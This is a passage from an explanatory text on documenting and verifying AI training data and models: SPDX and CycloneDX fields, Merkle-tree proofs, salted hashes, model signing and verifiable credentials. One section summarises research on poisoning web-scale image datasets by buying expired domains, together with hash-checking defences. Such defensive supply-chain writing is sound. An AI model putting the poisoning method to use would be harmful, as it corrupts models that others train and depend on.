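The first three tests are less demanding than they sound, because they show only that the format has somewhere to put a piece of information, and a free-text field can hold almost anything. Rajbahadur and colleagues concede this about the medical device rules, where the good match is partly due to general fields for summaries and comments. The 40% figure is more informative because it is a rough measure of how much of the work a program can do when the model's maker has not written a record. The other 60% would need a person or the maker's help.

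The fields are also still changing. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 on 26 January 2026, for testing only. Bennet (2026), who co-chairs the group for the two profiles, writes in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that the new version revises both profiles and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. She announced a second candidate, but SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) listed no final release by 12 October. One change deprecates a dataset field already in use, *intendedUse*, and SPDX's page for that field directs authors to a general field that any entry can use. A program that reads records must therefore identify which version of the format each one follows, which is why the G7 list includes an element for it.

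### Datasets in CycloneDX

CycloneDX has had dataset fields since version 1.5, and its makers call a record that uses its AI features an ML-BOM. The quicker way to record a dataset is to describe it inside the model's card, with a name, a description, a classification, a note of any sensitive data, and the people responsible for it. That block has no field for a version, a hash or a licence. The dataset can also be declared as a separate component, like a software library, which has fields for all three and for pedigree. This is a good practical reason to follow OWASP's advice and declare each dataset as a component.

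The two formats match the G7's elements roughly as follows. The CycloneDX column assumes that the dataset is a separate component.

| G7 element | SPDX 3.0.1 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `name` (required) | `name` (required) |
| Description | `description`, `intendedUse` | `description` |
| Content | `datasetType` (required) | `mime-type`, free text |
| Identifier | `spdxId` (required), `externalIdentifier` | `purl`, `externalReferences` |
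| Hash | `verifiedUsing` | `hashes` |
| Provenance | `originatedBy` (required), `dataCollectionProcess`, `dataPreprocessing` | `supplier`, `pedigree` |
| Statistical properties | No direct match; `datasetSize` gives bytes | No direct match; `graphics` can hold charts |
| Sensitivity | `confidentialityLevel`, `hasSensitivePersonalInformation` | `classification`, `sensitiveData` |
| Dependency relationship | Relationships between entries | `pedigree`, `dependencies` |
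| Licence | Declared and concluded licence (both required) | `licenses` |

Both formats also have a version field and store the name of the hash algorithm next to the hash. These fields fill two of the gaps in the G7 list if the author uses them. CycloneDX is the more permissive format because it requires only a type and a name for each component.

The choice for M's developer probably depends on which format its customers' programs already read. SPDX has more built-in fields for describing how data was created, while CycloneDX has a more obvious place to record what a dataset was derived from and who is in charge of it. Neither has a field for the share of a dataset that came from each source.

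### Standards for buying data and for loading them

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM, designed its data provenance standards for companies that receive a dataset and have to decide whether they may use it. The standards reached version 1.0 in 2024 and have three groups of fields, for the source, the provenance and the permitted use. Besides the licence, the fields cover where the evidence of people's consent is, which countries the data originated in, and where the recipient may store and process the data. SPDX 3.0.1 has no dataset fields for consent or geography. The Alliance routinely asks for the country of origin, although Friedman and Leiserson put it among the fields that are hard to fill in. Companies can usually find out the country when they buy customer records from one supplier, but usually not when they crawl the web.

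Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is for people who want to load a dataset and train on it. It builds on schema.org, the vocabulary websites use to describe their content to search engines. A Croissant file lists the dataset's files with their locations and hashes, then describes the structure inside them, for instance that each record has a question in one column and an answer in another. A training program can then read the data without custom code. Hugging Face generates Croissant files automatically for many of its datasets.

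Rajbahadur and colleagues criticize Croissant, datasheets and model cards for often describing the data or the model separately from the software around it. To find out which products contain the withdrawn news articles, a customer needs both a Croissant file for the dataset and a record that connects the dataset to M and M to the products.

The developer of M could reasonably use three of these together. Croissant would describe the layout of the 150,000 records, the Alliance's fields would go into the contract file for the news articles, and an SPDX or CycloneDX file would be the main record, with links to the other two. The drawback is that the same licence would appear in three places, and somebody would have to keep them consistent.

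### Known unknowns

If the licence field for the web pages is blank, the developer may not have looked for a licence, may have found none, or may prefer not to answer. The field may also not apply. A *known unknown* is an entry that replaces the blank to record that the information is missing.

Friedman and Leiserson expect the fields for origin, lineage and country to be frequently empty for the models that most people use, because large AI companies often treat their training data as a trade secret. They would still keep the fields. If a widely used form has a line for the origin of the data and a company has to write "not disclosed" on it every time, customers may start to ask why.

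The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells authors to say so when the information for any of four elements is unknown: the version of the tool that produced the record, the system version, the model version and the model's hash. It gives no such instruction for the dataset elements, although datasets have the largest gaps.

In SPDX, the licence value NoAssertionLicense can mean that the author tried to determine the licence and failed, did not try, or is deliberately giving no information. NoneLicense means that the author determined that there is no licence. Under CISA's 2026 rules for software, authors should separate what they don't know from what they are withholding, but NoAssertionLicense alone doesn't show which applies. The author can add the reason as a comment, which will help a person but not a program.

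Both formats also allow a whole list to be marked as incomplete. In SPDX, an author can mark each relationship's list of targets as complete, incomplete or not known to be either. CycloneDX has a similar label with more specific values, so an author can state, for example, that only third-party components are missing.

Known unknowns change the result of a search. Suppose the news agency asks whether M learned from delivery 117, which the developer never bought. A search of the record finds no path from that delivery to M. But the record lists two ancestors with undisclosed training data, the existing model and the dialogue-writing model, and either may have learned from the agency's articles. The correct answer is therefore "not that we know of". If the author had left the two gaps blank, a program might have answered "no".

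The drawback is that an author can easily leave gaps that look honest. They can enter "no assertion" for the type of data, both licences and the presence of personal information, and the SPDX record will still be valid.

### A record for the running example

Below is part of an SPDX 3.0 record for the dataset behind M. It omits the header, the licence statements and the separate entries for the three sources, and it shortens the hash.

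```json
{
  "type": "dataset_DatasetPackage",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:m-data-1",
  "creationInfo": "_:info",
  "name": "Fine-tuning data for M",
  "software_packageVersion": "1",
  "description": "100,000 web pages, 40,000 news articles, 10,000 AI-written dialogues",
  "originatedBy": ["urn:example:developer"],
  "builtTime": "2026-03-10T09:00:00Z",
  "releaseTime": "2026-03-10T12:00:00Z",
  "software_downloadLocation": "urn:example:private-store:m-data-1",
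  "software_primaryPurpose": "data",
  "dataset_datasetType": ["text"],
  "dataset_datasetSize": 612000000,
  "dataset_dataPreprocessing": ["quality filter", "exact deduplication", "shuffling"],
  "dataset_hasSensitivePersonalInformation": "noAssertion",
  "verifiedUsing": [
    { "type": "Hash", "algorithm": "sha256", "hashValue": "9f2c..." }
  ]
},
{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:link-1",
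  "creationInfo": "_:info",
  "from": "urn:example:m-data-1",
  "relationshipType": "contains",
  "to": [
    "urn:example:crawl-3-march",
    "urn:example:news-delivery-118",
    "urn:example:dialogues-9-march"
  ],
  "completeness": "complete"
},
{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:link-2",
  "creationInfo": "_:info",
  "from": "urn:example:dialogue-model",
  "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
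  "to": ["NoAssertionElement"],
  "completeness": "noAssertion",
  "comment": "The model's maker does not disclose its training data."
}
```

The top block is the dataset's own entry. The number of records from each source appears only in the description, because the format has no field for it. The developer has not checked the web pages for personal information, so the field for personal information is set to "noAssertion".

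The middle block connects the dataset to its three sources. The identifiers point to the exact crawl, delivery and run, so this part of the record works as a bill of lots. "Complete" is the developer's claim, which no program can confirm by reading the record. The last block records a known unknown. The dialogue-writing model had training data, but the developer can't name it, and the comment gives the reason.

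Licences are awkward to record because SPDX requires exactly one declared and one concluded licence per dataset, but the merged dataset falls under the news contract, the terms of the dialogue-writing model and whatever terms apply to 100,000 web pages. The developer can join several licences with AND, which means the user must comply with all of them, and can use NoAssertionLicense for the web pages. The reader must work out whether the licences are compatible, since the record is valid even if the news contract forbids passing on the articles and another licence requires it.

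### What IBM has published for Granite

Published records for real models are harder to find than specifications. One of the better-known is IBM's for Granite 4.0, a family of open language models. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes how the company released metadata about the models and their datasets as JSON, the text format used in the example above, drawing on both SPDX and CycloneDX. IBM can now generate model cards from the metadata instead of writing them by hand, and customers can use it to compare models or check automatically whether one meets their internal policies.

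Rakesh Jain, who manages the data platform behind Granite, contrasts this with the usual model card on Hugging Face, a text file that every company writes differently. JSON is easier for a program to read, but it standardizes only the syntax. If each company chooses its own field names, a customer with models from ten companies still has to translate ten sets of names. A shared format would make that unnecessary.

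IBM calls the release a first step towards a full AIBOM, which it says would cover models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. Jain expects the rest to be fairly easy because most of the necessary metadata already exist inside the company. But IBM is an unusually favourable case, since Granite ranked first in Stanford's index of how open AI companies are about their models. A machine learning engineer at a start-up told Rajbahadur and colleagues that the company usually put off documentation, and that the engineer then spent a lot of time explaining things nobody had written down.

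## Identifying the exact data

The SPDX record for the dataset behind M contains a SHA-256 value that begins with 9f2c. A customer can use this value to check that they have the right file, but they mostly care about the text in the file.

If a customer loads the file into a database and exports it again, the text of every article stays the same, but the database may return the rows in a different order, and then the hash no longer matches. Recompressing the file with a different setting also changes the hash. Even the same setting may produce a different hash, because gzip, a common compression program, normally writes the original file's name and date into the compressed copy. The record should at least specify whether the hash covers the compressed file or the text.

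### Agreeing on the bytes

*Serialisation* means turning a record into a sequence of bytes. Most programs treat these two lines as the same record, but their hashes are completely different:

```json
{"title": "Flood warning", "year": 2026}
{"year":2026,"title":"Flood warning"}
```

To get matching hashes, the developer and the customer need a *canonical* serialisation, which is a set of rules that allows only one sequence of bytes for each record. The rules for M's dataset might put the fields in alphabetical order, remove the spaces between them and fix one way of storing accented letters, since Unicode allows both a single "é" and an "e" followed by an accent. *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking that a training job followed its agreed recipe, computes its hashes over a canonical serialisation. Rules that remove too much detail, for example by turning every letter into lower case, could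 give the same hash to two texts that would train a model differently. The developer has to publish the rules with the hash so that others can repeat the calculation.

With rules for a single record, the developer can hash each record separately. That gives 150,000 hashes of 32 bytes, or 4.8 MB. Sorting the hashes makes row order irrelevant. A stray comma changes only one hash, so the customer can see which record differs. The list is rather long for a bill of materials, but a Merkle tree reduces it to one value.

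### Building a Merkle tree

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give exact rules for such a tree. They wrote them for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, but they note that the mechanism would suit any binary data. With four records, the calculation goes like this:

1. Put a zero byte in front of each record and hash it. This gives four *leaves*: A, B, C and D.
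2. Join A and B, put a byte with the value one in front, and hash the result to get their parent, AB. Do the same with C and D to get CD.
3. Join AB and CD in the same way. The result is the root.

```
leaf   = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ record)
parent = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)
```

The sign ‖ means "followed by". The extra bytes distinguish leaves from parents. Without them, someone could pass off the 64 bytes of A ‖ B as a record in the dataset and still get the correct root.

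When the number of records isn't a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below the total. For M's dataset, that is 131,072. The other 18,928 records go to the right branch, where the same rule applies. The root is only 32 bytes, so the developer can put it in the bill and sign it. The root needs a label, because a program that treated it as an ordinary file hash would report a mismatch.

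### Proving that one record belongs

The news agency may want to confirm that a certain article is in the dataset, while the developer doesn't want to show it the other 149,999 records. Suppose the article is the third record in the four-record tree. The developer sends the agency the hashes D and AB. The agency computes C from its own copy of the article, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get a root. If this root matches the one in the bill, the article is in the dataset. To fake a match, the developer would need different data with the same hash.

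The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree. *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for a data marketplace, gives the number of levels for *n* records as log₂ *n*, rounded up. A tree with 17 levels can hold 131,072 records, and one with 18 can hold 262,144, so M's dataset needs 18 levels. Proving that one record belongs to the dataset therefore takes 18 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 576 bytes. (Under the rules of Laurie and colleagues, records in the smaller right-hand branch need 16 hashes or fewer.) A dataset of 5.5 billion records would need only 33 hashes.

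The agency must have the record exactly as the developer stored it, including any fields it added. For example, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hashes each training example together with its source, its licence and a digest of the preprocessing. If the leaves included these fields, the developer of M couldn't relabel a licensed article as a free web page after publishing the root, although it could have used the wrong label from the start.

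The proof also doesn't show that M learned from the article. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses a Merkle root in a scheme for pricing training data. It says the root protects the integrity of the records but doesn't prove that anyone ran the training correctly.

### Proving that a record is absent

If the agency asks for proof that a withdrawn article is *not* in the dataset, an ordinary Merkle tree is of little use, because however many other records the developer proves are there, the article could still be among the rest. The simplest solution is for the developer to hand over all 150,000 leaves. The agency rebuilds the root from them to confirm that the list is complete, then searches the list for the hash of its article.

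The developer can give a shorter proof by sorting the leaves by hash before building the tree. It can then show the agency two neighbouring leaves, one with a lower hash than the article's and one with a higher hash. If the article were in the tree, it would be between them. This takes two ordinary proofs, or about 1.2 KB at most. But the proof fails if the tree isn't sorted, and somebody has to check that by going through the whole list once. Sorting also loses the original order of the records, which *OVIG* needs because its checkers reconstruct the training batches and replay some of the steps.

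Either way, the agency learns only that these exact bytes are absent. The dataset could still contain a copy of the article with one comma missing. Whether M was trained on the article is a separate, harder question. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), statistical methods for checking what a model learned from can usually show only that some data were used, not that they weren't.

### Lists of web addresses

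Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption, and everyone who wants to train on them has to download the images. Publishers release lists instead of images to avoid copyright trouble and storage costs. LAION-5B, a list from the non-profit LAION, has more than five billion entries, and the images would take up several hundred terabytes.

Hashing such a list fixes the addresses but not the images found there. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and serve a different image at the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that, at 2023 prices, about $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier list. That share is about 40,000 images, and researchers had already changed models' behaviour by tampering with similar shares of their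 training data. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had done this to LAION-400M or to a smaller list called CC3M and found none.

LAION-5B came with hashes at the time, but they covered only the text of each image's URL and caption, so a swapped image would have gone unnoticed. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had hashes of the images themselves, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

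The defence is to store a hash of each image when the list is made and to discard any download that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues persuaded the maintainers of six datasets to publish such hashes and added an option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, to check them. Checking the hashes stops the attack, provided that the images were sound when the maintainer hashed them.

Rejecting every file whose hash has changed also discards a lot of usable data, because most changes are harmless. Websites resize their images, convert them to a new format or upload a sharper version. CC3M had 3.3 million images in 2018. Five years later 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original hashes. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. The share of ordinary web pages that still match would probably be even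 lower, since many include a date, an advertisement or a list of recent posts that changes daily. If the developer of M published addresses and hashes for its 100,000 pages, it should hash the extracted text instead of the whole page.

### What large web datasets do now

Dataset publishers differ in how they identify the exact data. LAION (2024) withdrew LAION-5B after a researcher found links to suspected child abuse images in it. In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned list of 5.5 billion links. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the new dataset consists of a hash of each image file and the address where LAION found it.

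LAION had computed the hashes in early 2023 to protect against swapped images. It later compared them with child protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images, and found 2,236 links to remove without having to open any of them.

Carlini and colleagues report that the LAION datasets use SHA-256, whereas LAION mentions MD5 and SHA-1. The difference matters a little because people can construct two files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash. Someone who made an image before LAION listed it could therefore have prepared a harmful replacement with the same hash. Someone who buys the domain later still can't swap the image undetected, because they would have to match the hash of an image they didn't make.

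Other publishers have not followed. Carlini and colleagues later added to their paper three datasets released after its first version, and none had image hashes. In August 2026, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues released a list of 1.3 billion video addresses. *LAION-BVD* (2026), their paper, doesn't mention a hash for each video. One possible reason is that YouTube, which hosts 97% of the videos they downloaded, offers the same video in several formats, each with its own hash. Another may be that a stranger can't buy a YouTube address the way they can buy an expired domain.

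Videos disappear, however. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried to download 130 million videos and got about 80 million. Research institutions can request these 80 million files, which is the safer way to repeat the experiments. Without a hash, it is hard to tell whether a copy is complete. The paper gives the collection's length as 13.5 million hours, while LAION's download page, *Dataset Versions*, gives 10 million.

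Two teams can name the same dataset but train on different data because some files are missing. DataComp-1B is a list of 1.39 billion image addresses. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports that about 1.12 billion of them worked. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024), which used several sizes of DataComp, reports downloading less than 90% of the images and getting close to the reference results without matching them. A bill that lists only "DataComp-1B" would be accurate but would not identify which images a team used.

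Replacing dead links makes this worse. *Theia* (2026) describes a download program for Incidents1M, a list of photos of accidents and disasters. The program needed exactly 100,000 images, so whenever a link failed, it tried another from the remaining 1.7 million. It also checked that each file had downloaded completely. Running it a month later would again give 100,000 intact images, but not the same ones. The developer can fix this by hashing the downloaded images and recording the result in the bill of lots.

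The most reliable solution is to keep copies of the images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) archives its 12 million images, citing a Pew Research finding that about 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were gone a decade later. It can do this because the images are in the public domain. When an image must be removed, a written procedure selects a similar replacement from about 25 million spares. This keeps the dataset the same size and similar in character, but the dataset still needs a new hash.

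### Snapshots

A snapshot is a frozen copy of data that keep changing. Friedman and Leiserson point out that version numbers may not work well for such data and suggest a release identifier with a time stamp. A time stamp alone can be misleading. When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, it published a snapshot of the English edition twice a month, and each took nearly a day to make. The snapshot dated 1 June could therefore include an edit to one article and leave out an earlier edit to another. It could also include vandalism that an editor removed ten minutes later, and a hash of the snapshot would cover the vandalism too.

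Friedman and Leiserson also warn that hashing can be difficult for very large collections, such as documents in a shared repository. Hashing each record helps because most of the work doesn't have to be repeated. If the news agency corrects one article without changing its position in the list, the developer recalculates one leaf and at most 18 parents. A program can find what changed between two snapshots by starting at the two roots and going down only where the hashes differ.

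This also means the developer doesn't have to choose between 52 full copies a year and a fragile chain of changes. The developer stores each version of an article once, in a file named after its hash. A weekly snapshot is a list of 40,000 hashes, which takes up 1.3 MB. If the agency withdraws an article, the developer deletes one file instead of searching 52 copies. The article's leaf can stay in the tree, so the proofs for the other articles still work.

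Laurie and colleagues define a *consistency proof* for data that only grow. It shows that a new tree begins with exactly the records of the old one, in the same order. If the developer adds 5,000 dialogues at the end of the 150,000 records, the proof takes at most 19 hashes. A customer who has checked the old dataset then needs to check only the new dialogues. Correcting even one article among the old records makes such a proof impossible.

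### Near-duplicates

The developer of M removed only exact copies from the crawled pages, so a blog post that copied a news article and added a line at the end would have stayed in the data. The 46.48% redundancy in open-instruct-v1 also counts only exact matches, so the true overlap is probably higher.

Comparing short runs of words makes near-copies of text easier to find. An article of 1,000 words contains 996 runs of five consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle affects five of them, so the two versions share 991 of 1,001 distinct runs, or 99%. The developer has to choose how much overlap counts as a match. A threshold of 95% will miss an article that somebody cut in half, while one of 30% may flag two agencies' reports that quote the same press release.

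*Perceptual hashes* for images and sound are designed to stay the same or change only slightly when the picture or recording changes slightly. COYO-700M, another list of image addresses, includes one for each image. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) cuts a recording into chunks and builds its Merkle tree from a fingerprint of how each chunk sounds, because any change to an audio file changes its ordinary hash.

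Perceptual hashes would have kept many of the 1.8 million changed images in CC3M, but Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on them for security, since an attacker can alter an image until its perceptual hash matches that of the original. They are better suited to searching for copies, such as when the agency withdraws an article or a photo. Somebody can check a false match from a search in a minute, whereas a false match during a download puts the wrong image into the dataset. A careful developer would store both kinds of hash, using the exact one to check data and the approximate one to look for copies.

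### Hashes of guessable personal data

A published hash can reveal the data if someone can guess it. For example, a clinic might publish a hash of each record in a dataset, where a record contains a patient's name, date of birth and a yes or no for diabetes. Someone who knows the name and date of birth needs to hash only two possible records, and the one that matches reveals the diagnosis. If they don't know the date of birth, there are about 73,000 possibilities over a hundred years of birth dates, which a laptop can try in well under a second.

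Even if the developer keeps the list of leaves secret and publishes only the root, inclusion proofs can reveal the hashes of other records. In the four-record example, the developer sent the agency D, which is the hash of somebody else's record. Every inclusion proof for a tree of two or more records reveals at least one hash, and the first is usually the neighboring leaf.

The remedy is a *salt*, a long random number that the developer adds to each record before hashing it:

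```
leaf = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ salt ‖ record)
```

Anyone testing a guess now has to guess the salt too, which is practically impossible with 32 random bytes. To prove that a record belongs to the dataset, the developer reveals the record, its salt and the usual 18 hashes. Salting turns the hash into a *commitment*. *ZKPROV* (2025), a method for proving which dataset a language model came from, describes commitments as hiding (outsiders can't read the value) and binding (the developer can't change it later). Each record needs its own salt, because the first proof would reveal a shared salt and expose all the other records to guessing.

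Salts also prevent the useful kinds of matching. The same article has a different hash in every dataset, so the agency can't search for it without the developer's help, and LAION couldn't have compared salted hashes with the lists from the child protection organisations. The short proof of absence also fails, because nobody can tell where a missing article would have been in the sorted list.

For M, the developer could reasonably leave the news articles unsalted, since nobody will guess a whole article and the agency already has the text. The crawled pages are riskier and should be salted, because the developer hasn't checked them for personal information and some may contain little more than a name and a phone number. If someone named on a page later asks for it to be removed, the developer can delete both the page and its salt, and the hash that remains in the tree can't then be used to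 test guesses.

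## Establishing who vouches for the record

A matching hash shows that the customer has the data the record describes, but anyone can compute a hash. A stranger who swaps some of the news articles in M's dataset can also write a new record with new hashes and put the developer's name on it. To detect this, the customer needs a signature on the record that the stranger can't produce, and a reason to believe that the signing key belongs to the developer.

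The developer signs the record with its private key, and the customer checks the signature with the matching public key. Because the record contains the dataset's hash, the signature indirectly covers the dataset. The signature doesn't cover a document that the record links to without including its hash, such as a web page with the licence terms.

### From a key to a name

The news agency and the developer have a contract, so they can exchange public keys when they sign it. A customer who finds M on a website has to rely on a third party.

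Traditionally, the third party is a *certificate authority*, an organisation that checks who somebody is and signs a certificate linking their key to their name. The certificate may last a year or more, and the developer has to protect the private key all that time. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that a leaked key lets attackers sign malicious files.

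An organisation can also publish its public key on its own website. The customer then trusts that only authorised staff can upload files there.

A newer method replaces the long-lived key with a login. It comes from Sigstore, an open-source signing project, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how it works for AI models:

1. The developer logs in to an account, and the login provider issues a token that identifies the account. An automated training job can have an identity of its own.
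2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The developer's software signs the model.
4. The signature and the certificate go into a public log.

The certificate has expired by the time a customer checks the signature, but the log entry shows that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

| How the customer links key and name | What the customer relies on | How it can fail |
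|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange | The meeting or contract | It is impractical for thousands of strangers |
| Long-lived certificate | The authority's identity check | A thief can use a stolen key until somebody notices |
| Website | The organisation's control of its domain | An intruder can replace the key, or a stranger can buy the domain after it lapses |
| Login | The login provider and the certificate authority | A thief can take over the account |

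With any of these methods, the customer has to know which name to expect. Sigstore's checking command requires the signer's identity and login provider, because otherwise a valid signature from anybody would pass. CoSAI bases its advice on this point, which it calls the *claimant model*. The customer first decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature, and then believes the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, the customer trusts that signer less. This gives a large company a reason to be careful, but does little to deter someone who can open a new account.

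CoSAI goes too far when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If a file is faulty, the signature proves that the producer released it, which seems more likely to help the person suing.

### Signing a list of files

A model usually consists of many files, such as the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model. Signing each file separately would leave the customer with many signatures and no way to notice that one file came from an older version. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for signing the files together, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format's core as a list of all the files with their hashes and a single signature over the list.

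The signing program hashes each file, writes the list of hashes in a canonical form and signs it. The signed list is a separate file, so the model doesn't change. The customer's program checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the list. Someone who needs only some of the files can check just those. OMS works with ordinary certificates, bare keys and Sigstore logins.

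The developer of M could list the model files, the 15 files of training data and the SPDX record together and sign them all at once. Maruseac and colleagues already include datasets among the files that one signature can cover, whereas Sigstore's announcement describes datasets as a future extension and *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) describes them as the next step. These accounts can all be right if the format can list a dataset's files but has no standard fields yet for where the data came from. Maruseac and colleagues say that work on such fields is under way. Until those fields exist, the developer needs the SPDX record to document the sources and OMS to sign the files.

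Merging data also makes signatures harder to check. The news agency can sign delivery 118 as a whole, but once the developer has shuffled the articles in with other data, no file matches the agency's signature. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) give each data item its own hash, so that a training computer can check a batch that mixes items from several suppliers. They also move the hashing to the graphics processors that do the training. On an ordinary processor, hashing GPT2-XL, a small model by today's standards, took up to 26 seconds. Their method was up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets.

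### How widely developers sign and check

Few people sign their changes when signing is voluntary. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. Outsiders couldn't readily check even those signatures, because Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). In a sample of GitHub projects, *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on only 9.65% of the changes that people had pushed themselves.

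Signing works better when the publisher's system does it automatically. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The paper's example of a model page with a "Signed" badge is for Llama 3.1, which Meta made. The customer checks the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so it shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that Meta made the model. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the customer also downloads the model, signature and certificate from NVIDIA's service. An attacker who took over that service might be able to replace all three, so a careful customer would get the certificate once and keep it.

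Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, tried a similar approach in an experiment that OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes. Kaggle signed each model during the upload under the uploader's Kaggle login. Uploaders had nothing extra to do, but the customer had to trust Kaggle to know who its users were.

The tools are still immature. Sigstore released version 1.0 of its signing software in 2025, but the package page for *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the latest version as of May 2026, labels it "Alpha". Red Hat's *Release Notes* for its signing product list model signing as a "Technology Preview".

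Checking models lags behind signing them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, notes that users still have to check models manually when their systems download them. The check need not take long. In Kliukovkin's test, hashing a model as it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. Kliukovkin proposed building the check into KServe, a popular platform for running models, but the proposal was still under review.

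Many users run a *quantised* copy of a model rather than the files its developer signed. A quantised copy stores the model's numbers with less precision so that it fits on a smaller computer, and it often comes from somebody else. That person can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the signature would be just as valid on a sabotaged one. To check the copy, a user would have to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular repositories of quantised models, and none recorded all the settings needed to do this. When they worked out the missing settings for four of the repositories, seven of the eight files they produced matched the published ones exactly, so better records would probably solve much of the problem.

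### Letting each supplier sign its own claims

The developer of M can sign the whole record, but it wasn't there when the agency's reporters wrote the articles. Two years after dataBoM, Barclay, Preece and colleagues designed a system in which the people who know about each part can vouch for it themselves (*Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models*, 2021).

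It uses *verifiable credentials*, which are machine-readable sets of claims about a person or thing. The *issuer* makes and signs the claims, the *holder* keeps the credential, and the *verifier* asks to see it. For delivery 118, the news agency would be the issuer and M's customer would be the verifier. The holder would be a program, called an agent, that represents the delivery and answers requests about it.

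Each party has a *decentralised identifier* (DID), an address that leads to a document containing the party's public key. Barclay and colleagues registered a web domain for an invented university, UniOfScience, which gave it the DID `did:web:uniofscience.com`. A verifier's software turns the DID into a web address, fetches the key from the university's site and uses it to check the signature. No central body has to issue the identifier, but the verifier still has to know that the domain belongs to the university.

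Their sample credential for a dataset has two claims:

```json
{
  "Hash of Data": "0xFFEE...AA1122",
  "Data Ethically Sourced": "YES"
}
```

The model's BoM is a credential too. The publisher fills it in, signs it and issues it to an agent that represents the model. The BoM lists the datasets and, optionally, the people who worked on the model. In the full design, each dataset and person has a DID, so a program can follow the links and request the current credentials from every dataset's agent.

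A doctor or a banker who uses the model is unlikely to have software for checking signatures, so Barclay and colleagues built a web page, the AI Scrutineer, that does it for them. The user scans a QR code, and the page shows the model, its datasets and its contributors as a graph. A green tick means that the publisher signed the information and that nobody has altered it.

In a modest evaluation, Barclay and colleagues connected the system to one of Google's demonstrations of model documentation and filled in the BoM partly with simulated metadata. The system could issue, retrieve, check and display the BoM, which showed that the idea was technically feasible. They left user tests and the question of how to run the system at scale for later. Scale could be a serious obstacle, since every dataset and model needs an agent that stays online. In the sample BoM, the link to the dataset's agent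 is a local network address instead of a DID, so nobody outside that network could have followed it.

### "Data Ethically Sourced: YES"

Suppose a customer receives the sample credential along with the dataset. The customer's software fetches the university's key and confirms that the signature is valid, that the university hasn't revoked the credential, and that the dataset's hash matches the one in the credential.

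The customer's checks verify only that UniOfScience made the claim. They would still pass if the university had collected the data without asking anyone's permission, because the key would be the same, the signature would still be valid and the hash would still match. They would also pass if the university had believed a contractor who lied to it, or if by "ethically sourced" it meant only that it had paid for the data.

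The two claims look alike and have the same signature, but the customer can test only the first. Anyone with the dataset can recompute the hash, even if they distrust the university, but they can't confirm the "YES" from the dataset.

Barclay and colleagues assume that the verifier trusts the publisher to provide accurate information, and they acknowledge that the system is useful only to the extent that this trust is justified. Elsewhere they write, less carefully, that a user who trusts the publisher can be assured that the information is "accurate and up-to-date", but a trustworthy publisher can still be mistaken. The green tick next to a dataset may also mislead the non-experts it is meant for, because it looks like approval of the dataset.

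The claim would be more useful if it were narrower and came from somebody in a position to know. If the ethics committee itself signed the statement "Our ethics committee approved this collection on 4 May under reference 212", the customer would have something to look up and somebody to ask. Barclay and colleagues suggest that inspectors or regulators could also issue credentials. An inspector's signature proves no more mathematically than the university's, but the inspector has less reason to lie and may have looked at the evidence.

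### Revoking a credential and showing part of it

If the agency withdraws delivery 118, the delivery's old credential still passes the signature check, so the verifier also needs a current list of revoked credentials. Hyperledger Aries, the software the AI Scrutineer is built on, keeps this list on a blockchain. When a user opens the page for M, the AI Scrutineer can request proof from the delivery's agent and find that the credential is no longer valid, even if the developer has never updated M's BoM. This is an advantage over a signed file on a customer's disk, which doesn't change when a credential is revoked.

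But a revocation helps only if the issuer makes it and somebody opens the page to see it. A university that lied about its sources is unlikely to revoke its own credential. The reason for a revocation also needs investigating, since the agency might have withdrawn the delivery over a libel claim or a billing dispute.

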